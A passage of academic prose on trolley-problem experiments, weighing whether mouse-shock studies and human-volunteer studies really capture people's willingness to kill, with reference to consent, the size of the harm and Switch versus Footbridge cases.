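Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) distinguish between whether an experiment engages people, whether it resembles everyday life and whether it sets off the same mental processes as the real situation. The shock experiments clearly engaged people, as students in the mouse experiment rated their discomfort at an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale. It is much less certain whether redirecting a shock involves the same thinking as killing someone.

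Because the experiment used mice, its results may not show how people would treat humans. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets argue that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and they found that empathy for mice didn't affect the results. But many people who would never kill one human to save five see nothing wrong with killing one animal to save five. Nozick discussed a position of this kind, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Someone who holds it could press the button without hesitation and still refuse to divert the trolley.

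Using human victims removes this doubt but introduces another, about consent. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets said they used mice because people would have to consent to being shocked, and volunteers would distort a basic premise of the trolley problem. The later study presented the people with electrodes on their wrists as volunteers. On Thomson's 2008 account, the workman's lack of consent is a central reason not to turn the trolley onto him, so a deontologist might redirect a shock to a volunteer without giving up any constraint on killing.

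The size of the harm also matters. Many deontologists think a constraint grows stricter as the harm gets worse, and Thomson allowed the bystander to infringe trivial rights. If resistance grows faster than the harm, experiments with shocks will underestimate the resistance to killing. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgments of hypothetical trolley cases involving money resemble their judgments of cases involving death. This gives some support for using small harms to study which cases seem worse than others, but not for using them to estimate how many people would kill.

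All the shock experiments also have the structure of Switch, and none required participants to use one person's body to protect the others. The experiment closest to a real Footbridge had people drag a child's photo across a screen, and the child lost only a meal.
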